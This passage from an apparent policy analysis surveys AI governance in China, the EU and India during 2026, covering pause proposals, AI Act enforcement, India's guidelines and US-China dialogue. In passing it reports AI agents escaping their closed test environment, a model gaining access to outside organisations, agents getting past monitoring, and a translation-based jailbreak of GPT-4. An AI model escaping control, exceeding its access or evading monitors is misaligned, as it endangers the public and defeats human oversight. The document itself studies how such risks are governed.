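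China is competing hard in AI, but the public evidence does not show a government effort to reach superintelligence first. This could change quickly. The Qiushi essay suggests that people close to the leadership now take an intelligence explosion seriously. A government that believes one is possible has more reason to fear it, but also more reason to want to control it first. If American leaders keep insisting that the winner will take everything, getting control first will seem more urgent to Chinese leaders.

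### Beijing's reply to Amodei and doubts about a pause

In his September essay on pacing, Dario Amodei sought China's cooperation but also argued that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping US chip controls. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. ABC News reported that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

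Beijing's objection was understandable, since Amodei was asking China to accept limits while the United States tried to keep it behind. But the ministry's reported reply did not address his warning about dangerous agents or give terms on which China might agree to slow down. The next day, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries increasingly needed to cooperate on AI. Cui no longer speaks for the government, so he could be friendlier without committing it to anything.

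Chinese academics had already discussed a more specific proposal. In June, Anthropic suggested that leading laboratories in several countries, including the United States and China, might slow or pause together if each could verify that the others had stopped. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) is sceptical, arguing that companies can train models secretly in private data centres, that no independent body exists to check them, and that several generations of models would appear while governments negotiated. It also argues that too many start-ups and open-source groups work on AI for a pause to cover everyone.

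The Fudan researchers also doubt Anthropic's motives. The company had filed for a stock market listing at a valuation of $965 billion three days before it published the proposal, and it released two new models five days after. Its limits on military use mainly protect Americans. The researchers also cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to help the NSA use its Mythos model, including for offensive cyber operations. A Chinese reader could reasonably ask why China should trust a safety proposal from a company that helps an American intelligence agency.

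These are good reasons to distrust promises, but Anthropic made verification a condition, so they don't show that a verified pause would be a bad idea. The objection about small developers is weaker than it looks, because very few of them can afford to train a frontier model. The Fudan researchers do not discuss what China should do if verification could be made to work. Race thinking is evidently present in China too, since the researchers assume that no major state wants to limit its own capabilities and say that such states treat rapid progress in AI as essential to their security.

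Other Chinese scholars prefer smaller steps. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University counts cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control over AI agents among the risks that China and the United States share. He wants the two governments to decide which departments are responsible, which incidents they must report to each other and how often their experts should meet. His colleague Zhou Bo suggests clear conditions for making contact in a crisis, and neither scholar called for a pause. China Daily published their views in *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) on the day Xi met Trump in Washington. It is a state newspaper, so the government was probably content for foreigners to read them.

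### Sincere concern or diplomatic advantage

China's safety language could reflect sincere concern. The Qiushi essay is evidence for this because the journal's main readers are Chinese officials, and warning them about AI does little to win votes at the United Nations. China also committed to human control in 2023, well before the incidents of 2026 made human control a popular cause.

But most of what Beijing has offered other countries also brings it diplomatic advantage and requires little sacrifice. It builds goodwill by sharing models, and it looks responsible next to a US president who rejects global rules. Its new organisation requires China to give up almost nothing.

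Both explanations may be true, since a government can fear a technology and still benefit from saying so. "Human control" may also mean something different to Chinese officials. When they worry about losing control of AI, they may be thinking of a system that spreads forbidden political ideas as well as one that copies itself to foreign servers. That concern would be sincere, but it would not necessarily make anyone outside China safer.

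China's conduct will be better evidence than its speeches when safety conflicts with its other goals. Suppose tests showed that a new Chinese model could help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen. If regulators stopped the company from publishing the weights, they would be giving up foreign users for safety. If they allowed publication and only made sure that the model avoided forbidden political topics, diplomatic advantage and domestic control would better explain China's position on AI safety. The promised standards will be informative for the same reason. Rules that let officials halt a training run over signs of dangerous behaviour would restrain Chinese companies in a way that more labels on AI-generated videos would not.

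Incident reports would be another test of Beijing's concern about AI risks. Even a government that mainly wants to look responsible will gladly discuss an American accident like the one at Hugging Face. Promptly telling Washington about a similar failure at Alibaba or DeepSeek would be much stronger evidence of concern, because it would be embarrassing and might reveal what Chinese models can do.

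Accepting foreign inspectors would be even stronger evidence that China takes AI risks seriously, but a refusal would be hard to interpret. China could be worried about AI and still refuse, because it has fewer advanced chips than the United States and may fear that inspectors would help American spies find its weak points. Its requirements for its own companies are a fairer test, because it can stop a dangerous release at home without trusting the United States.

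## The European Union: binding law and its influence abroad

A European Union (EU) law addresses the dangers of the most capable AI models and lets officials fine developers who break it. Neither the United States nor China has a similar national law. But few European companies work near the frontier, so the law will do little about frontier risks unless it changes what American and Chinese developers do.

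### Duties on models and duties on uses

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. It treats powerful models separately from sensitive uses. A general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it is capable enough to cause harm on a large scale, even if nobody uses it for sensitive decisions. An AI system, even a simple one, is "high-risk" if people use it for decisions such as hiring or lending, or if it helps keep a product such as a medical device safe.

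| | Models with systemic risk | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | The model's developer | The company that supplies the AI system |
| When the duties apply | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Who enforces them | The European Commission, the EU's executive | Mostly national authorities |

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risks, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. These risks include biological weapons, cyberattacks by the model and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act does not cover military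 uses or limit how capable a model may be.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. This threshold is 10 times the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training. DeepSeek-V3's training took only about a third of the operations needed to reach the European threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, or change the threshold, and it will have to keep doing so as training becomes more efficient.

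### The code of practice

The Act gives little detail on how to test a model or what counts as reducing a risk. A voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, supplies that detail. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's chapter on safety and security. The other two chapters cover transparency and copyright.

Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a company that follows the code writes down how it forecasts its models' abilities, what will trigger its tests, how it will respond to dangerous results and who is responsible. It then looks for risks, tests for them and keeps monitoring the model after release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

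The code also requires independent outside evaluators. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. A company is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not find a qualified evaluator. Few people are qualified to assess frontier models, so the second exemption could excuse many companies.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act, but it has to prove compliance another way and can expect more questions from officials.

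### Enforcement and the first cases

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three, in order of severity. The office can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to evaluate it, with access to source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to fix a problem, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. A developer can also offer commitments that the Commission makes legally binding.

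The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the maximum would exceed €9 billion. But 3% of a year's sales is only about 11 days' worth, and a company might value a month's lead over its rivals more than that. The threat of losing European customers altogether is probably a stronger deterrent.

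The office is small for this work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that it had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a recommendation for at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

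Officials did start quickly. They sent their first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In the autumn they questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic about a model that had gained access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Officials also wanted to know which incidents had affected the EU, what the companies had changed and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

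The European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

It is unclear whether the Act applies to these incidents. It excludes models that a company uses for research before putting them on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains, and both incidents happened during testing. The Commission could argue that the Act requires developers to deal with risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling it. If the exclusion covers these incidents, the law will have a serious gap. Developers test their strongest models and use them for AI research before releasing them, and an agent that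 escapes at that stage can attack a European hospital as easily as one that escapes later.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties on high-risk uses. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, lending and policing, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, a year later than planned.

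The Omnibus also moves AI in machinery to separate product rules, and the Commission must add comparable protections to those rules by August 2028. It softens the requirement for companies to teach their staff about AI, and gives companies with generative AI already on the market until December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to its output.

Other parts of the Omnibus are stricter than the original Act. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer whose system was not meant for this can still break the law by failing to install reasonable safeguards. The AI Office also gained more authority over products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

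The duties on frontier models remained, and their enforcement began on schedule. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause in regulation.

### The pressures behind the delay

The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were not ready. This is a reasonable excuse, since a manufacturer cannot easily design a product to meet a standard that does not exist.

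European industry had also asked for more time. In July 2025, more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause that would have covered general-purpose models too. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed delaying the high-risk rules. It was already worried about competitiveness. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned in a 2024 report for the Commission that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies.

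The US government was pushing in the same direction. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Judging by the final text, this pressure probably mattered less than pressure from within Europe. If US pressure had mattered more, lawmakers would probably have weakened the duties on frontier models, which fall mostly on American companies. Instead, they postponed duties that affect thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers.

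The Omnibus shows that competition can lead lawmakers to weaken binding law, at least where many domestic companies bear the cost. But it also shows that law is harder to abandon than a voluntary promise. The AI companies' 2024 pledge on elections expired, whereas changing the Act took a public proposal, votes in the European Parliament and months of negotiation. Mondaq (2026) reported that the talks stalled in April over product rules. The Omnibus took effect only six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied, and if lawmakers had failed to agree, the stricter law would have stayed in force.

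Lawmakers could delay the high-risk rules again, and the frontier rules have not yet been seriously tested. Most leading American developers agreed to the code, but they did so before the Commission could fine anyone. Officials will face more pressure if they try to withdraw a popular model. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law in July 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price". The fine shows that the Commission will still act against American companies, but Trump's threat could make it more hesitant in its first AI cases.

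### How European law could reach developers abroad

EU officials can decide what a company in California must do before it sells a model to Europeans, though they cannot order it to stop training the model. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this influence on foreign companies the "Brussels effect". It works only if the company wants European customers enough to obey, and if following the European rule everywhere is cheaper than making a separate version for Europe.

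Frontier models seem to fit this pattern. Europe is a rich market of about 450 million people, and training a separate model just for that market would be extremely expensive. Once a company has tested a model for biological risks and strengthened its safeguards, it has little reason to remove those safeguards for customers elsewhere.

Other rules are easier to confine to Europe. A company can label AI-generated images for European users alone, or release a product there months later than in the United States. It can also withhold a product from Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with some of its Llama models, blaming unpredictable regulation. A Chinese developer of open-weight models may earn so little in Europe that leaving would cost it almost nothing, and Europeans could still download copies from elsewhere.

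There is little evidence that companies have changed their behaviour. Most of the leading American developers signed the code, which suggests that they want European customers and find its terms tolerable. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, before the code existed, so signing it may have required little of them. The code has also become a reference for people who write safety policies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for developers, draws mainly on the code, but also on other sources, including California's AI safety law.

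Outside evaluation is a better test because companies resist it more. The code has called for independent evaluators since 2025, but Anthropic gave METR employee-like access only in the autumn of 2026, after that summer's incidents and at about the time of the White House Accord, so European law was at most part of the reason. There is also little public evidence that any developer has delayed or redesigned a frontier model because of the Act's safety duties. So far, the law seems to have standardised what companies write about safety more than it has changed how they build models.

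### The argument over middle powers

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that safety advocates should stop using Europe to pressure American and Chinese developers. Middle powers are countries with some economic and diplomatic weight but far less AI power than the United States or China. Leicht calls the code's safety chapter a very effective tool, but doubts that the EU could enforce any part of it that became a real burden on a developer. The developer would ask Washington for help, and Europe has too much to lose from American retaliation.

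Leicht also thinks the Brussels effect works best when it attracts little political attention, because officials can agree on technical rules and companies can get used to them before politicians object. This worked for the EU's data protection law, but AI is now one of the most prominent issues in world politics. Leicht expects even a Democratic administration to be unenthusiastic about Europeans regulating American AI.

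On this view, the attempt can also do harm, because American opponents can dismiss safety rules as European imports, and governments in middle powers lose trust in advocates who ask them to use their influence for a global mission. Leicht wants advocates to help these governments protect their own countries, with better defences against misuse and plans for what happens if AI moves income from their workers to American companies. If these countries become stronger, they might also have more say over AI development later.

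Franklin (2026) argues for a larger European role in a forum essay. Franklin thinks the rift between Europe and the United States gives European governments more room to talk to China, which used to see many of them as American allies first. They could seek agreement with China on how to handle incidents and on which warning signs should lead developers to change course. They could also impose mandatory rules on every developer that wants access to their markets. If China accepted some limits, cautious American companies could more easily argue that safety does not mean falling behind, and a president after Trump might join. Franklin admits that the argument relies on "a heavy dose of hope".

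Others want the EU to use the powers it already has. In November 2026, three European AI policy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to enforce the Act fully, including with fines and withdrawals if necessary. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they also want the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about their computing use and test results. The most demanding duties currently depend largely on developers' own declarations.

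Leicht is probably right that Europe cannot dictate how American companies build AI. But regulation and resilience are less opposed than Leicht suggests, because regulation can give a government information it needs to protect itself. The AI Office can legally compel a developer to explain an incident, while the White House framework for testing models is voluntary, at least on paper. If the office learned that new agents could get past a common monitoring method, it could warn European hospitals and power companies even if it never fined anyone. The office would need more technical staff and a way to share warnings without exposing companies' secrets.

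### What the Union seeks, and where its members differ

The Commission wants an international agreement on AI safety. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, has pursued one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, arguing that attacks like the one on Hugging Face cross borders and will happen again. The EU also supports a call by Finland, Norway and 20 other governments for a new international body to monitor AI safety, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

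Officials in Brussels became more hopeful after the American midterm elections in November, when the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Uuk reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen hoped to discuss worldwide AI rules with Congress but expected this to take time. Congress can pass laws and delay a president's plans, but it cannot make Trump negotiate a treaty.

National governments have often been more worried than the Commission about the cost of regulation. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models while the EU was negotiating the Act. In June 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for the Act to be paused, while the Commission was still defending the timetable. Governments can also weaken a law by neglecting it, and their delays in setting up national authorities helped justify the Omnibus. They have less influence over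 the frontier rules because only the Commission enforces them, although governments help set the Commission's budget and can propose changes to the law.

Member states, rather than the Commission, hold some of Europe's power over AI. They control their own armies and intelligence services. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export its chipmaking machines, and it has already limited sales to China at Washington's urging. Leicht thinks that countries with this kind of position in the chip industry have real leverage over AI development but that using it would be economic suicide. If the Netherlands threatened to cut off American chip suppliers, it would risk one of its most valuable companies and its main military alliance for a safety policy that other EU members might not support.

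## India: access, development and independence

India has no developer near the frontier and no company that frontier developers depend on as they do on ASML, so it has less direct power over AI than the European Union. But it has about 1.4 billion people, a large software industry and a government that wants to represent developing countries. The government has worried more about losing access to AI than about losing control of it, although its emphasis began to change in late 2026.

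### Guidelines instead of a law

In November 2025, India's technology ministry published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025), drafted by a committee of officials, academics and lawyers. The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", because existing laws on data, consumer protection and crime could deal with many of the risks. The regulators for finance, telecoms and other sectors would supervise how people use AI in their fields but, unlike the European Union, India would not regulate the underlying models.

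One of the guidelines' seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", puts responsible innovation before caution when all else is equal. All else is rarely equal when a new model might help someone make a weapon, so the principle is weaker than its name suggests. A month later, the government's Press Information Bureau (2025) stressed that the guidelines do not allow unrestricted use of high-risk AI.

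The committee listed loss of control as one of six kinds of risk. It recommended that people review AI decisions at critical points, and that automatic circuit breakers take over where people are too slow, as in high-speed trading. It also warned that AI systems might work together through covert channels. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents worked together to escape their closed environment.

Ravindran and colleagues wanted India to assess risks from evidence of actual harm, and told regulators to give priority to "real and present harm". This works well for deepfakes and biased hiring decisions, because officials can count the victims, but badly for disasters that have never happened. The committee partly allowed for this by recommending simulations and research into future dangers, but most of the measures it proposed were voluntary.

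### The promise of a law

The incidents of summer 2026 led to a debate in India about binding rules and independent testing, as Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported. In the government's first response, reported in Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026), unnamed technology ministry officials said that India was "not at the frontier end" and so had no reason to pause its research, but they planned to tighten the rules on reporting incidents. Since 2022, companies in India have had to report cyberattacks to the government's computer emergency team within six hours. But an American company whose agent escaped would probably have no duty to tell India unless the agent reached Indian systems.

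Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, soon went further, saying on 8 October that the "time has come" to regulate AI, according to Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026). He promised a consultation paper within a month, focusing on AI safety and deepfakes, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later he said that AI's risks now justified a law, EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported. Less than a year earlier, the ministry's own committee had found no need for one.

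Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that the ministry blamed recent developments in advanced models for the delay, which had reached about four weeks. This is believable, since American companies had just disclosed weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and a paper mainly about deepfakes would have looked out of date. But models will keep advancing, so the ministry could use the same excuse every month. India could publish a short law on testing and incident reports first and leave the technical details to regulators, who can revise them more easily.

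### The AI Safety Institute

India announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025 (IndiaAI, *India Takes the Lead*, 2025). IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, set it up as a hub that distributes work to universities, companies and research bodies, each of which creates a small unit to do its share. This arrangement is cheap and draws on experts whom a ministry could not hire. But a team spread across many sites may find it hard to test a secret model quickly, because each site is another place the model could leak from.

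IndiaAI wants the institute to produce tools and standards that suit Indian conditions, and safety approaches relevant to the developing world. This work could help people outside India too. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got GPT-4 to answer many harmful requests by translating them into languages such as Zulu, because its safeguards worked best in English. India has 22 officially recognised languages and many more in daily use, so Indian testers could find similar gaps that American developers would miss.

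Progress has been slow. In October 2026, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, still pointed to a lack of Indian benchmarks, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). That month, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) called for an institute as if the country did not have one, although the government had announced one 20 months earlier.

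### Why exclusion can seem the greater danger

It makes sense for an Indian minister to work hard on a danger that India can reduce, even if another would be worse. An AI system might escape its operators and cause enormous damage around the world, but the minister can do little about this because the developers who might cause it are in California or Hangzhou. A foreign government might also cut off the chips or models that Indian banks and hospitals had come to rely on. That would hurt India in particular, and India can prepare for it by buying chips, training engineers and building its own models.

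Rules that delay AI equally in rich and poor countries would also do more harm in the poor ones. The guidelines describe AI that helps diagnose patients in rural clinics and teaches children in their own languages. A village with no doctor may gain a lot from a system that is right most of the time, while a patient in London who can see a specialist gains much less.

Foreign suppliers have also denied India technology before. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict trade in nuclear technology, and India did not receive an exemption until 2008. In the 1980s, the United States refused to sell India the Cray supercomputer it wanted, so Indian engineers built their own. Officials who remember this may suspect that AI safety rules are a way for the leading countries to keep their lead.

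Scher and colleagues' draft treaty gives some basis for the suspicion. It would open India's chip clusters to inspection, but at first only the United States and China would have seats on its council. Sudeep Shrivastava, the chief operating officer of India's AI programme, has called for wider consultation on safety rules. India would have good reason to demand a seat before accepting such a treaty.

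But the argument from access doesn't justify leaving frontier risks to others, because India is heavily exposed to them. Its digital payment system, UPI, handled about 20 billion transactions in August 2025, and an attack that stopped it for a day would affect even shopkeepers who have never used a chatbot. *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns*, an August 2026 column in Business Standard, described frontier AI as both a systemic risk to operations and a geopolitical risk, and urged India to improve its testing and oversight. The ministry officials who saw no reason for India to pause gave no argument against asking others to pause. India could support a slowdown among frontier companies while continuing its own research.

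### Chips, open models and Project Glasswing

If India mainly fears exclusion, it can be expected to seek supplies from abroad while making itself harder to cut off. Its recent choices mostly fit this. Ravindran and colleagues counted disruption to AI supplies, from concentrated markets or political instability, among AI's systemic risks. By the end of August 2025, the government was offering start-ups and researchers more than 38,000 AI chips at subsidised prices and building a secure cluster of 3,000 newer chips for strategic uses.

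American export controls could have limited this effort. The Biden administration's "diffusion framework" would have let a middle-tier country such as India import about 50,000 advanced chips between 2025 and 2027 without special arrangements. That figure is not exactly comparable with the size of the Indian government's pool, which contains several kinds of chips, but a country with hundreds of universities and thousands of start-ups would probably have reached the limit. The Trump administration dropped the framework, but India had already seen how much its plans depended on American decisions.

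Models can also become unavailable, as happened in June 2026 when the US government made Anthropic withdraw two of them. They returned on 1 July. On 3 July, IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reported that India was negotiating with the United States for access to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which India wanted to use to test the security of its critical digital infrastructure.

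The Glasswing talks make it harder to separate the fear of being denied access to AI from the fear of AI itself. If a model can find flaws in a payment system, the system's owners can fix them, but a country without such a model has to hope that no attacker finds them first. Access to these models is therefore a safety measure, though it may also reveal India's vulnerabilities to a foreign company.

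Open models are another way to avoid being cut off. In January 2025, Vaishnaw said that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. India had banned dozens of Chinese apps in 2020 after a deadly border clash, so it was unlikely to trust a Chinese company with its citizens' data. Hosting the weights itself would let India use the models without sending that data to DeepSeek.

Prime Minister Narendra Modi made a broader case for openness at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. According to PMINDIA's official account of the speech, *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he said that some countries and companies treat AI as a strategic asset to develop in secret, but that AI will benefit the world only when people share it. He argued that open code would let millions of young people make AI better and safer. His argument often holds for ordinary software flaws, which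 more people can find when the code is public, but less so for dangerous abilities, because users can remove an open model's safeguards.

In November, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the government might ask defence, aerospace and other critical sectors to favour Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. Foreign governments could not switch off the Indian models, but these would probably be weaker, which could matter against attackers with better ones. India could reduce this problem by using foreign models to look for flaws and Indian models to run its systems.

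Ordinary industrial policy, as well as fear of exclusion, could explain these choices. The government pays up to 25% of the computing costs of four start-ups that are building Indian models, mostly in return for shares, so it has a financial interest in their success. A rule that sent them military customers would serve that interest as well as being a precaution. The attempt to get access to Glasswing is better evidence of fear, since it does nothing for Indian developers.

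### What 90 countries endorsed in New Delhi

The New Delhi summit gave India a chance to put access at the centre of international talks. The Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers of the summit's declaration: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Early reports gave lower numbers because some countries joined late. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88. The endorsers include the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel.

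They could all agree partly because the declaration requires so little of them. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". One short section, on "secure and trusted AI", favours voluntary measures led by industry and welcomes a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks, which any country may use if it chooses. The declaration does not mention biological weapons, loss of control or limits on what anyone may build.

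The first summit's declaration was very different, and the one from Paris was somewhere in between:

| Declaration | Endorsers | United States | China | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes | Calls for safe AI but does not describe severe risks |
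| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Does not mention them |

None of the three declarations is binding. The leaders in New Delhi also had little to negotiate. The Council of the EU circulated a draft (*AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026) on 10 February, nine days before the date on the final text, and the two are almost identical.

Most of the declaration is about spreading AI. It supports cheaper access to computing and connections, open-source applications where appropriate, training for workers, and shared research facilities. Companies also made two voluntary commitments at the summit, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). One was to provide evidence about how people use AI, which could help governments see who is benefiting and who is being left behind.

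### A bridge or a host

India's supporters think it could bring developing countries into safety work. In September 2026, *The door is open* (2026), an opinion article in Hindustan Times, urged the government to shape AI safety in a way that helped India and set an example for emerging economies. The newspaper's October article on the safety institute warned that if India waited, others would decide what safety means for the developing world. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had already cited India's part in a ministerial statement at the Seoul summit as a sign of political appetite for a national safety institute that could contribute to international work.

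On the other view, India, as host, moved the summits' attention from risk to deployment. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), from the American education company DeepLearning.AI, described a "decisive shift" from theoretical hazards to spreading the benefits of AI. Modi encouraged this reading when he said that some people see fear in AI while others, including India, see fortune. But in the same speech he said that command must remain in human hands, and he called for labels on AI-generated content, like the nutrition labels on food.

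The declaration supports the second view, but India did not start the change. The French hosts had already replaced "Safety" with "Action" in the summit's name in 2025, and the United States had refused to sign the Paris declaration. India probably could not have kept strong language on risk and won American support, since the head of the US delegation rejected global governance of AI that same week. India chose a text that almost everyone could accept, which kept the two leading AI powers in the process but did nothing to make either more careful.

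The case for India as a bridge depends more on what might happen next. The guidelines state that testing a model for fairness in India requires Indian data, and that safety tests require computing power. Countries that gain both will therefore be better able to check the models they import. But someone still has to run the tests, and a ministry that receives cheap chips may use them all for new products. India's reach is also limited. Only 12 African countries endorsed the declaration, and Nigeria and South Africa did not.

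India would be a more convincing bridge if its safety institute tested frontier models in many languages and shared the results with governments that cannot run such tests. The guidelines recommend that the institute represent India in the international network of government testing bodies. India was not among the network's ten founding members in 2024, which included Kenya.

Ravindran and colleagues also recommended that India keep working on AI governance through the United Nations, the G20 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They finished their paper before China founded its cooperation organisation in July 2026 and before France and five other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security that November, so their advice does not settle India's position on either. China's organisation promises developing countries the kind of access India wants for them, but India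 has reason to be cautious because China hosts it and Pakistan is a founding member. At the United Nations, India can argue for access without joining a rival's project, but the United States and China can ignore what the other members decide.

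## What governments agreed in 2026

The presidents of the United States and China discussed AI at their meetings in May, September and November 2026. They agreed to hold talks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but accepted no limits on what their countries' companies may build. Other governments discussed AI at the United Nations, and a few signed a new declaration in Paris.

### The meetings in Beijing and Washington

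After Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower aim on television. He said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. His remark appears in *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an essay that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished in July.

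The summit's main phrase was "strategic stability", but the two governments meant different things by it. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared their written accounts and found that Washington presented a set of deals while Beijing presented a doctrine. Two months later, officials had announced few details of the AI dialogue, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

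The Biden administration had already tried talking to China about AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. This time, both governments mainly used their trade negotiators, according to a Reuters report that Fudan University cites. Trade negotiators meet often, so the talks are less likely to lapse. But they may treat safety as something to trade for chips or lower tariffs, and few of them know how to test an AI model.

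In September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. China's commerce ministry then said that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, Roytburg reports. Bessent had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. On 24 September, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The next day, the White House published a list of results that included the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

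China published its own list on 26 September, which appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both lists, and they are nearly identical:

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" a dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of a dialogue |
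| Subject | "Risks and benefits" | "Risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | The countries agreed to establish a communication channel | The countries agree to establish a communication channel |
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence" | "AI" |

The wording suggests that officials agreed on a text and then adapted it. Most of the differences are trivial, but the last is important. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's list, released the next day, does not mention any such agreement and calls the technology AI throughout. This is a reason to be careful with any claim that only one of the governments makes.

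According to China's list, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. This may matter for AI too, because if an automated system misbehaved during a confrontation near Taiwan, officers would need to reach each other within minutes, probably through a military channel rather than the finance ministries.

### The claim about military decisions

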